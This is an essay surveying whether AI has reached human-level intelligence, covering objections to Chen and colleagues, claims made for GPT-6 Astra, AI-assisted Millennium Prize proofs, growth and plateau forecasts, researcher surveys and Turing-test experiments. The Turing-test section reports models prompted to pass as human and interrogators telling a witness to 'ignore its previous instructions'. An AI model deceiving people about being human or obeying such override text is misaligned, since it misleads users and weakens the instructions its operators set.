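Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers, and in February they argued that models had reached the first two. The lowest tier is basic literacy and adequate conversation, the level of the Turing test, in which judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. The expert tier includes gold medals at academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier is revolutionary scientific discoveries, which very few people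 make.

They then answer ten objections. Some are about what happens inside a language model, some are about how it differs from a person, and the rest are about how well it performs.

### Whether language models understand anything

One objection is that language models are "stochastic parrots", which recombine patterns from their training data and so must fail on truly new problems. Landgrebe and Smith made much the same prediction, and this year's mathematical proofs count against both. Another objection is that language models lack a world model. Chen and colleagues reply that a system has a world model if it can answer questions about what would happen in different circumstances. Ali Hasan, a reader of Daily Nous, points out that this reply assumes right answers are enough for understanding, which Searle denied.

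A third objection is that the models know only words. This is no longer literally true, since many models also process images and sound, but much of what people know is never recorded. In Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), one contributor gives the example of judges. Legal scholars have found that language models decide cases more like law students than like judges, which the contributor attributes to published decisions leaving out some of the reasons that move judges. Image data would not supply those reasons, though records of judges' private discussions might.

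The philosopher Tim Maudlin attacks the inference from behaviour itself. In principle, an enormous look-up table could contain a suitable reply to every possible conversation. It would pass any test conducted by keyboard, yet nobody would call it intelligent. Such a table could never exist. If an interrogator types 1,000 characters from an alphabet of 30, there are

30¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10¹⁴⁷⁷

possible inputs, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Maudlin grants this, but says that the example still proves that good behaviour does not guarantee intelligence.

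He is right about that, but Chen and colleagues need only the weaker claim that behaviour is good evidence of intelligence. A language model is far too small to store a reply to everything people might ask, so unlike a look-up table, it has to work out most of its answers somehow. Maudlin thinks that whatever process it uses is unintelligent, but the look-up table example cannot show this.

Maudlin also argues that the same behaviour can be good evidence in one case and poor evidence in another. A shopper can usually recognise real fruit at a glance, but should look more closely after learning that imitations are common. Engineers built language models to produce the kind of text that people write, so fluent text from a model is weaker evidence of other abilities than the same text from a person. Chollet made a similar point about chess. These arguments are a good reason to test those other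 abilities directly and on new problems, but not to ignore the results.

### Bodies, goals and alien minds

Chen and colleagues think several other objections confuse intelligence with features that people happen to have. Some critics object that language models have no bodies, but Chen and colleagues reply that we would call an alien intelligent even if it spoke to us only by radio. The physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and nobody thought him less intelligent for it. They also deny that a mind must have a sense of self, or that its abilities must match ours. People cannot control eight arms independently, as an octopus can, but that does not count against human intelligence.

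Daniel Story, another reader of Daily Nous, pointed out that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by the tasks that humans can do, yet when critics name a human ability that the models lack, such as controlling a body, Chen and colleagues call the demand anthropocentric. The alien on the radio may well be intelligent without meeting their definition. *Turing cycles* (2026) similarly argues that they slip from general intelligence to AGI. Chen and colleagues could reply that moving a body is not a cognitive task. That would save the definition but limit their claim to mental tasks that need no body, which excludes the work of a surgeon or an electrician.

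Another objection is that language models do not set their own goals. Chen and colleagues accept this, but compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, understood as giving accurate answers only when asked. Will Conner replies on Daily Nous that general intelligence plausibly requires forming new goals in new situations and adapting one's behaviour to pursue them. He thinks the oracle comparison barely addresses this.

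The oracle is a good comparison for tasks that consist of answering questions, but many human tasks involve more than that. A person who runs a research project, for example, spends much of the time deciding what to do next. Agents can do some of this once a user has set the overall task. People also do much of their paid work at someone else's request, so waiting for instructions is not a serious failing in a machine. How long it can then work without help matters more.

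### Learning, reliability and the choice of bar

The strongest objections are about performance, because they concern abilities people need for ordinary mental work. Critics say that language models learn inefficiently, since children pick up a concept from a few examples while models need vast amounts of data. Chen and colleagues answer that a chess master who took ten years to learn the game is as good as one who took a year. That is true of chess, but the two masters would perform very differently at a new game. AI researcher Joscha Bach told Musser that a truly intelligent system would have read far less than we have and would learn much better.

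People's work often requires them to learn new things, such as a firm's own software or a client's habits. A language model can pick up a new pattern from examples within a conversation, and a harness can save notes for it. But developers normally stop adjusting the network's numbers before release, so the model does not keep learning from its work as a new employee does. David Duffy, commenting on Daily Nous, compares this to Korsakoff's syndrome, a disorder in which people struggle to form new memories. He rightly adds that such people are still generally intelligent. However, many of them could not learn a new job. So a system can have general intelligence, as Chen and colleagues define it, without matching people across the range of mental tasks.

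Language models also hallucinate, which means that they present false information as fact. Chen and colleagues reply that people have false memories and biases too, and often assert them confidently. But an expert can usually say which of their answers are shaky, as another reader of Daily Nous points out, and that lets other people check the right ones. This matters most in long tasks. If each step has a 99% chance of being right and nobody catches the mistakes, the chance of getting 100 steps right is

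0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

At 99.9% per step, the probability is about 0.90. A worker who catches most of their own mistakes can do far better than the first figure, even if they make just as many.

The remaining objection is that the models have not brought the economic benefits one would expect from human-level AI. Chen and colleagues say that speed, efficiency and profit may result from general intelligence but are not part of it. They complain that industry leaders ask for perfect reliability and instant learning, which no person has. Their complaint is fair, but employers do expect nearly everyone to be reasonably reliable and able to learn.

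A critic on Leiter Reports accuses them of lowering the standard when it suits them. They say it would be unfair to expect a machine to match number theorists at number theory and physicists at physics, since no person does both. The critic objects that the machine has data, memory and energy that no person has, and compares their claim to firing a projectile from a huge cannon and announcing that we have achieved flight. But the extra resources make the machine more expensive to run without making its answers worse.

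Chen and colleagues have a strong case if human-level AI requires only breadth and competence, but their evidence is not enough if it also requires learning a job over several months, physical skill or the reliability of a good employee.

### The claims made for Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). He thought people might look back on Astra as the model with which AGI arrived. He was especially impressed that it could operate a user's computer, filling in forms and moving through spreadsheets, often at superhuman speed. A few days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". Both men had a commercial interest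 in the claim, since OpenAI sells access to Astra and Nvidia is a major partner of OpenAI.

Neither defined AGI or named a test for it, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) observes. When a reporter asked Brockman whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026) took this to mean that AGI is now a marketing term. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called the term irrelevant.

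Under OpenAI's charter, a system counts as AGI if it works largely by itself and does better than people at most of the work that has economic value. Chen and colleagues reject economic value as a standard. The two best-known claims that AGI exists therefore give each other little support, since a system could meet either standard and fail the other. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer software.

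Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, would be amazed if Astra had matched all human cognitive abilities. He told Information Age he was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. He is probably right, but his standard is higher than that of Chen and colleagues, who require only almost all cognitive tasks. A long list of ordinary tasks that Astra fails would refute their claim, but a few odd failures would not.

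Like Aguilera Briones, Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asks which humans and tasks such a claim refers to. She does not think Astra has achieved AGI, because there is no stable definition to judge it by. Without one, though, nobody can confidently say it hasn't either. Brockman had pointed to Astra's high score on ARC-AGI-3, a test of how well a system learns unfamiliar games, but the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, said it was not claiming Astra was AGI. Cognitive scientist Gary Marcus answered Huang with a list of ten tasks that he and policy researcher Miles Brundage had proposed earlier. His reply is more useful because anyone can check whether a system has done the tasks.

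### Proofs of famous open problems

The best new evidence for the view comes from mathematics. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) traces six months of results. In May, an OpenAI language model resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In October, OpenAI released 706 significant results at once. A solution to the Navier–Stokes problem came between these two events, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. Both problems are among the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize.

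#### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions could break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that such a flow can break down in a finite time by developing a singularity, a point at which the equations stop giving finite values. An unreleased model found the proof, not Astra. According to OpenAI's timings, quoted in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the agents reached the solution about 88 hours after the first of them started work. Astra then took another 17 hours to write and verify the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step.

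It is less clear how much of the idea came from the model. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had worked on related problems for almost a year with help from Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and had a breakthrough on 15 August. OpenAI started its effort on 1 September after hearing rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on their Codex sessions, and writes that he got no answer. These circumstances affect how much originality we should credit to the model, but not whether the proof is correct.

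#### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeta function:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

The sum works for complex numbers s whose real part is greater than 1, and mathematicians extend the function to all others except 1. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that every other zero has real part 1/2. It follows that the number of primes up to x, written π(x), stays very close to a smooth curve:

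|π(x) − Li(x)| ≤ c·√x·ln x

for all large x. Here Li(x) is the integral of 1/ln t from 2 to x, and c is a constant.

Alpöge announced on 20 November that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes his account of who did what. Alpöge chose the direction, which was to combine two ideas that had worked in a simpler "toy setting", and found the corresponding situation in the full problem. Then Claude "far outpaced" him. As an example, he says Claude suggested that a chain of steps called theta lifts should have length √X when the sum they were studying had length X. He expected this to astonish other mathematicians.

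The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code, two independent tools confirmed that it proves exactly that statement, and several separate programs checked the proof. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) adds that the proof's main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

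#### How far the proofs support the view

Hardly anyone expected this so soon. According to Williams, the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Expert forecasters had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem before the end of the year. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that with earlier results one could reasonably ask whether AI was solving only those famous problems that happened to suit it. He thinks this objection is harder to make about the Riemann hypothesis, because people had named it in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI.

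These results go beyond what Chen and colleagues claimed in February. If a new proof of the most famous problem in mathematics is a revolutionary discovery, AI has now reached their superhuman tier, at least in mathematics and with a mathematician's guidance. The comparison with Deep Blue no longer works well, because Claude is a general language model that people also use to write letters and programs.

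But no single system did all of this. Astra did not find the Navier–Stokes proof, and Claude did not work alone on the Riemann hypothesis. A sceptic on Leiter Reports asks what "it" refers to when people ask whether it is intelligent. Someone who says AI has reached human level may be combining the best results of several models, some of them unreleased and some helped by experts, while an employer or a patient gets only one of those models.

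Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at anything people can test conclusively, including AI research. Williams thinks the ability may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, so models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

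## The case for continued exponential growth and the case for a plateau

If AI still falls short of human level, the progress behind those proofs may continue until AI reaches it, or may level off first. People who expect growth to continue point to a decade of steady increases and to forecasters who keep guessing too low. Those who expect a plateau point to the history of other technologies and to abilities that they think today's systems cannot acquire.

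### The growth case

The inventor Ray Kurzweil gave the best-known early version of this view, which he called the law of accelerating returns. In a 2001 essay of that name, he argued that each generation of technology supplies the tools for building the next, so progress feeds on itself. His model can be written in two lines. W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers, V is the speed of the computers, and c1 and c2 are constants:

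V = c1·W

dW/dt = c2·V

Knowledge makes computers faster, and faster computers add to knowledge sooner. W therefore grows in proportion to itself, which gives exponential growth:

W = W0·e^(c1·c2·t)

If people also build more computers every year, the growth rate itself rises.

Kurzweil accepted that any single technology follows an S-curve, but he thought that a new one takes over as the old one levels off. His main example was the amount of calculation a dollar buys, which kept rising as electromechanical machines gave way to relays, then vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Since 1999 he has predicted human-level AI by 2029, and he kept that date in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024).

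The law is only a generalisation about the past, and a new technology may not be ready when an old one reaches its limits. Most people who argue for continued growth today rely on AI's own record. According to Genewein and colleagues, the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year for a decade, which multiplies it by about a million. AI's abilities have risen with it. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) calculate that the length of task AI can complete doubles about every seven months, and project that models will be about 5,000 times as capable as GPT-4 by 2030. The projection treats task length as a direct measure of capability, and they concede that the trend may not hold for real-world tasks.

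Proponents of continued growth also argue that AI has got past the obstacles people expected to stop it. When the gains from training on more text seemed to shrink, developers got further gains by rewarding models for correct answers and letting them compute for longer before answering. When people worried that good text would run out, developers had models learn from their own practice. These shifts to new methods resemble Kurzweil's succession of S-curves on a smaller scale. In March 2025, the writer Benjamin Todd argued that four sources of progress would keep working through 2028: training on text, training by reward, more compute at the time of answering, and better harnesses. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), he found that all four were still working.

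Finally, AI now does part of the work of improving AI. If that share keeps rising, progress could speed up even if funding and the number of human researchers grow more slowly.

Todd also compared old forecasts with what happened. In August 2025 he guessed that AI would score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. He was more optimistic than most, but AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to earn $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Of the groups he compared, only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. But forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or GDP, so this record supports fast growth in AI's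 abilities more than in its economic effects.

#### Forecasts that moved in 2026

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at the AI testing organisation METR, predicted that AI systems would reach a time horizon of 24 hours on software tasks by the end of the year. Within weeks, that looked too low. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, at which an AI system succeeds with a given probability. The best model METR had measured at the time of the prediction, Claude Opus 4.5, succeeded about half the time at tasks that take a person about five hours. The trend since 2019 pointed to a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, and Cotra guessed higher in case the trend had recently sped up.

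In February, METR measured Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. This was below the 24 hours Cotra had forecast for the end of the year, but it already accounted for more than half of the doublings Cotra had expected for the whole year. The measurement was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Even so, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) judged the forecast much too conservative and guessed that the time horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year.

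Cotra also gave a reason why growth might soon matter more than one would expect from the numbers alone. A one-hour task, such as fixing a single bug, is hard to divide among several people, but teams routinely break a year-long project into pieces. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some might manage a project while others did the pieces, and together they could work on projects of any length. She doubts that this will fully work, because people benefit from understanding the whole project and dividing the work well is itself a long task.

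The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its dates even further. Its scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described AI taking over AI research during 2027, which they considered the most likely year, though their median dates were later. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked the scenario's numerical predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that early progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to 75%. Kokotajlo's own median date slipped from 2028 to December 2030, according to the group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

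The group's dates began to move earlier again in early 2026. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028 for AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The next big change came in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean roughly AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Their main evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive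 model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up from AI by November.

The forecasters used several methods, which gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of the methods extend recent trends at one company. One model also gave the actual outcome less than a 4% chance, and the forecasters have not settled what was wrong with it. It needs correcting before anyone relies on it.

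Sentinel, another forecasting group, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, as Croxton (2026) reports in *'I was seriously wrong'*. A group's single date can hide wide disagreement among its members. In an earlier round, Sentinel's forecasters had individual median dates of 2030, 2030, 2031, 2038 and 2050.

### The plateau case

The case for a plateau starts with other technologies that improved exponentially and then stopped. Aircraft got much faster for half a century, but airliners now fly at about the same speed as the first successful jet airliners of the late 1950s. The clock speed of computer processors rose about a hundredfold between 1990 and the mid-2000s but has increased little since, because faster chips became too hot. Chipmakers kept improving computers by putting several processors on each chip, as Kurzweil would have predicted. No similar change gave airline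 passengers faster travel, because Concorde was fast enough but too expensive.

People who expect a plateau have a more specific reason to think that AI will slow down, which is that each gain costs more than the last. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a language model's prediction error, L, falls as a small power of the compute C used to train it:

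L ∝ C^(−0.05)

Cutting the error by 10% therefore takes about 8 times as much compute, and halving it takes about a million (2²⁰) times as much. Compute has so far grown fast enough to sustain steady gains. But a company that spends $1 billion on a training run can afford one eightfold increase, to $8 billion, much more easily than a second, to $64 billion.

People who expect continued growth can point out that small falls in prediction error have come with large gains in what models can do, and that better algorithms reduce the compute required. But finding better algorithms may also get harder. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues showed in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling computer chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

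This matters a great deal in Kurzweil's model, which assumes that a given amount of computing always adds the same amount of knowledge. Suppose instead that it adds less as knowledge accumulates, in proportion to 1/W. The second equation becomes

dW/dt = c2·V/W = c1·c2

and knowledge grows in a straight line instead of exponentially. Chip density did keep growing exponentially despite the rising cost, because the industry kept adding researchers. The question for AI is whether automated researchers can do the same. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives two reasons for doubt: researchers have to manage ambiguous goals, and they can wait a long time to learn whether a change has really improved a model.

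The results of 2025 gave this camp some support. Developers greatly increased the amount of training by reward and completed several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's. Ryan Greenblatt had thought this might produce very fast progress, but by August he judged in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that it had not brought any very large jumps. He still thought progress was somewhat faster than in earlier years, so the evidence was against a sudden leap but did not show a slowdown.

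Rising costs can explain why progress would slow but not why it would stop below human level, so people who expect a plateau there also argue that today's systems lack something essential.

#### LeCun and Marcus

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks machines will eventually match people, but not through language models. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that works on a different approach. In January 2026 he told the Financial Times that large language models are a dead end on the way to superintelligence.

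His main argument compares text with what a child sees. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the nerves from the eyes carry about 2 million bytes a second, the child has taken in

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes

That is about as much data as the text used to train a large language model, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. LeCun concludes that most of what people know about the world comes from watching it and acting in it, and that little of this knowledge is in writing. He wants machines to learn a world model that lets them plan by predicting the results of their actions. The version he favours predicts an abstract summary of what comes next in a video and ignores details nobody could predict, such as the movement of each leaf on a tree.

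The calculation shows how much data reaches the eye, but not how much of it a mind needs. One moment of vision is nearly the same as the next, and people who have been blind from birth reach normal intelligence. LeCun's argument is strongest for physical skills. In January 2025 he predicted that something else would replace the current kind of language model at the centre of AI systems within three to five years, which means by some point between 2028 and 2030.

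Marcus thinks neural networks lack the ability to reason with explicit symbols and rules. In his view, they are good at cases similar to their training data and unreliable outside it, so making them larger reduces their errors without removing the cause. He recommends combining them with programs that work on symbols, such as databases and logical reasoning systems. He published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022 and has continued to say scaling has diminishing returns. When Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, predicted in July 2025 that mathematics would progress rapidly, Marcus called it "pure fantasy", as Todd reports. Within about fifteen months, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

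Marcus was clearly wrong about mathematics. He could argue that the proofs support his recommendation to combine neural networks with symbolic programs, since Lean is such a program. That is only partly convincing, because in the Navier–Stokes case the agents found the solution before Astra verified it in Lean. The rest of his position concerns reliability on ordinary tasks, where no program can check the answer. The tasks he listed in his September reply to Huang test that more directly than any mathematical result.

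LeCun and Marcus expect progress to level off with one design and resume with a better one. If they are right, the date of human-level AI depends on how long it takes to find that better design, and researchers now have AI to help them look.

### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to change the economy over decades. People often group this view with arguments for a plateau, but it does not require AI to stop improving. Narayanan and Kapoor separate progress in AI methods from the slower work of building useful products, and both from the time that people and organisations take to change how they work. Factories needed about forty years to benefit fully from electric motors, because owners had to redesign buildings and production lines around them.

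They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a program that hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It had looked accurate in development, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases, partly because one of the signs it used was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

The comparison with electric motors weakens as AI approaches human level. Owners had to rebuild their factories around motors, but a firm could give a human-level agent an email account and the same instructions it gives a new employee. Laws, licences and questions of blame would still slow adoption in medicine or aviation. The early figures are inconclusive. Todd reports that people used AI for 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, which was more than the 4% most forecasters had expected but still a small share.

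Slow adoption is also compatible with very fast growth in ability. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, gives even odds that AI will take less than four years to go from being able to do 90% of knowledge jobs to being obviously smarter than the greatest human experts in 90% of fields. He expects AI at the first level to take longer than that to spread through the economy, so superhuman AI would probably arrive while firms were still adopting human-level AI. Narayanan and Kapoor also disagree with him about ability. For example, they doubt that AI will predict world events much better than trained people, because they think chance limits how well anyone can do this.

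### What the surveys found

Surveys of researchers gave later dates than most forecasters now do. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers for AI Impacts in autumn 2023. The survey gave dates of 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for full automation of labour. These are 69 years apart, though the questions differed mainly in whether they asked about every task or every occupation. A year earlier the dates had been 2060 and 2164.

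Grace and colleagues do not know why the two answers differ so much. People may have thought of physical work only when asked about occupations, or may have taken that question to be about when firms would adopt the machines rather than when the machines would be possible. Those asked about occupations had also just considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made full automation seem harder.

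Even for a single milestone, the wording of the question affected the forecasts. When asked for the year in which high-level machine intelligence would have a 50% chance, researchers answered 17 years away on average. When asked for its probability by fixed years, their answers implied 34 years. The published dates also depend on how analysts fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves (Adamczewski, 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*). A precise date such as 2047 is therefore better evidence that researchers were uncertain than that they expected anything in particular in the 2040s.

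They also got the order wrong. They expected machines to be able to wire a new house after 17 years, prove theorems worthy of the best mathematics journals after 22, and solve a problem as hard as a Millennium Prize Problem after 27. According to Todd, the median date for solving such a problem was about 2054 in a December 2024 follow-up. AI solved one in September 2026, while electricians still wire new houses.

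In a survey for a March 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76% of 475 respondents, mostly academics, thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. LeCun would agree, but so could someone who expects AGI soon from a new method. Developers have since changed their methods, particularly by training models much more heavily to reason and act, so it is hard to say whether today's systems use the approaches that the respondents doubted.

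More recent surveys ask about results that anyone can check within a few years. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In spring 2026 it asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives median answers of 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. All three groups expected the 80% time horizon to reach 3 to 4 hours by the end of 2026, and Todd says it reached 3 hours in April.

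The institute's *Introducing LEAP* now correctly reports that, in the panel's first round, the average expert expected 23% of the panel to say in 2030 that "rapid" best described AI progress. This is easy to misread as a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030, which is how Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reported it. The two differ because an expert could be nearly certain of moderate progress and still expect 23% of colleagues to call it rapid.

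Forecasts from other sources have moved earlier too. In 2020, the median forecast on the site Metaculus was that the first general AI system would arrive in 2062; by April 2026, the median was 2032, as O'Neill and colleagues note. These shifts show that people had underestimated AI, but they are not independent evidence about what comes next, because forecasters read the same news and one another's forecasts.

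### Where the two views part

Two people can expect the same test scores and still give very different dates for human-level AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the example of Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is decades away. They differ mainly over how much benchmarks reveal about progress towards it. The growth and plateau views disagree about these factual points:

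- Is measured ability still growing exponentially? The growth view expects doubling times to stay the same or get shorter, and the plateau view expects them to get longer.
- How much ability does each further tenfold increase in effective compute add, now that the easiest gains are gone?
- Can chips, electricity, training data and investment keep growing at their recent rates for long enough to reach human level?
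- Does AI speed up AI research faster than new improvements become harder to find?
- Do gains in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, carry over to work that depends on judgement?
- Can developers extend present systems so that they learn on the job and understand the physical world, or does that require a design nobody has found yet?

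## What passing the Turing test shows

Language models now pass the Turing test in its usual form, but people disagree about what passing shows. Chen and colleagues treat it as evidence for only the lowest of their three tiers of intelligence. Kurzweil treats passing one version of the test, on which he has bet money, as proof of human-level intelligence. What a pass shows depends on the rules, many of which Turing left open, and on what the judges ask.

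### The imitation game

Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss, and replaced it with one about a game for three players. A man and a woman sit apart from an interrogator, who knows them only as X and Y. The interrogator questions them in writing, ideally by teleprinter, and then says which is the man and which is the woman. The man tries to make the interrogator answer wrongly. The woman tries to help the interrogator and can insist that she is the woman, but the man can say the same.

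Turing then asked what would happen if a machine took the man's part, and whether the interrogator would decide wrongly as often as in the game between a man and a woman. He did not make clear at first whether the machine should pass as a woman, but he later had a man play the other part. Most researchers since have simply asked interrogators to tell a machine from a person.

Turing also predicted that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questioning. This figure is a prediction about computers around the year 2000, though people often use it as the pass mark. Turing's criterion is the comparison with the man and the woman. Copeland (2004), in *The Essential Turing*, traces the test to a 1948 report, where Turing described a restricted version using chess. In 1952 Turing suggested another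 version, in which a jury questions one contestant at a time, and said that a machine would need at least 100 years to pass.

Programs with very little intelligence can do well on the Turing test. ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s, imitates a psychotherapist by picking out key words and turning the user's statements into questions. PARRY imitated a paranoid patient, and in 1972 physicians found it hard to tell its transcripts from those of real patients. In 2014 the University of Reading announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the test because it had fooled a third of the judges, which met Turing's 70% forecast. The chatbot posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which gave judges an excuse for its poor English and the gaps in its knowledge.

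### The experiments of Jones and Bergen

The best-known evidence that language models pass the Turing test is Jones and Bergen's *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026). The two cognitive scientists released their first results in March 2025 and published them in May 2026 with a longer test added. They ran the same five-minute experiment on 126 psychology students and on 158 people from Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. Both times, they registered their hypotheses in advance. Each interrogator chatted with a person and a machine side by side and then chose which was human. A typical conversation had only eight messages.

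Some models got a minimal prompt, which told them that they were in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that they were human. It also described the game and recent news. The persona prompt added instructions to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table shows how often interrogators mistook the machine for the human over 1,023 games, and how often they chose correctly.

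| System | Chosen by students | Chosen by Prolific users | Chosen overall | Interrogators right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | 27% |
| LLaMa-3.1, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | 44% |
| LLaMa-3.1, minimal | 26% | 47% | 38% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5, minimal | 28% | 42% | 36% | 64% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 77% |
| GPT-4o, minimal | 17% | 25% | 21% | 79% |

To meet Turing's forecast, a machine must be mistaken for the human at least 30% of the time. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1 both manage this overall, even with the minimal prompt. ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, comes within seven percentage points of the threshold overall and within three among Prolific users, so reaching it cannot be much evidence of intelligence.

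Jones and Bergen used a harder standard: a machine passes if interrogators do no better than chance. Both models passed with the persona prompt, but in the student group both failed with the minimal prompt. GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt won 185 of 254 games. The 95% confidence interval for its win rate is about 67% to 78%, well above 50%, so its result is very unlikely to be due to luck.

Strictly speaking, a machine that wins 73% of the time is distinguishable from people, because reversing the interrogators' verdicts would make them right 73% of the time. Jones and Bergen explain that interrogators compare each witness with their own idea of how people and machines behave, and GPT-4.5 matched the interrogators' idea of a person better than real people did. They suggest that the human witnesses might have done as well if they too had been told to play an introverted 19-year-old.

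The persona prompt also raises the question of who deserves credit for the pass. Jones and Bergen reply that every program needs instructions, and that a language model without any would admit to being an AI. Their reply is reasonable, but the models did much worse when they had to work out for themselves how to seem human. Bergen said in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models could appear human-like but were perhaps less able to work out what that would take.

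The interrogators' questions limit what the result can show. They made small talk in 61% of games and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in half. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They did best when they typed something bizarre or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions, but few tried either. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least effective. When interrogators explained their verdicts, they most often cited writing style.

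### Stricter and longer tests

In *The Imitation Game According To Turing* (2025), Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues object that earlier experiments ignored Turing's instructions. They set no time limit for this reason, and ran the original game between a man and a woman as a baseline. They recruited participants at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand and excluded computer scientists and philosophers from the game with a machine, because Turing had said interrogators should not be experts on machines. After exclusions, they had 37 trials of each game.

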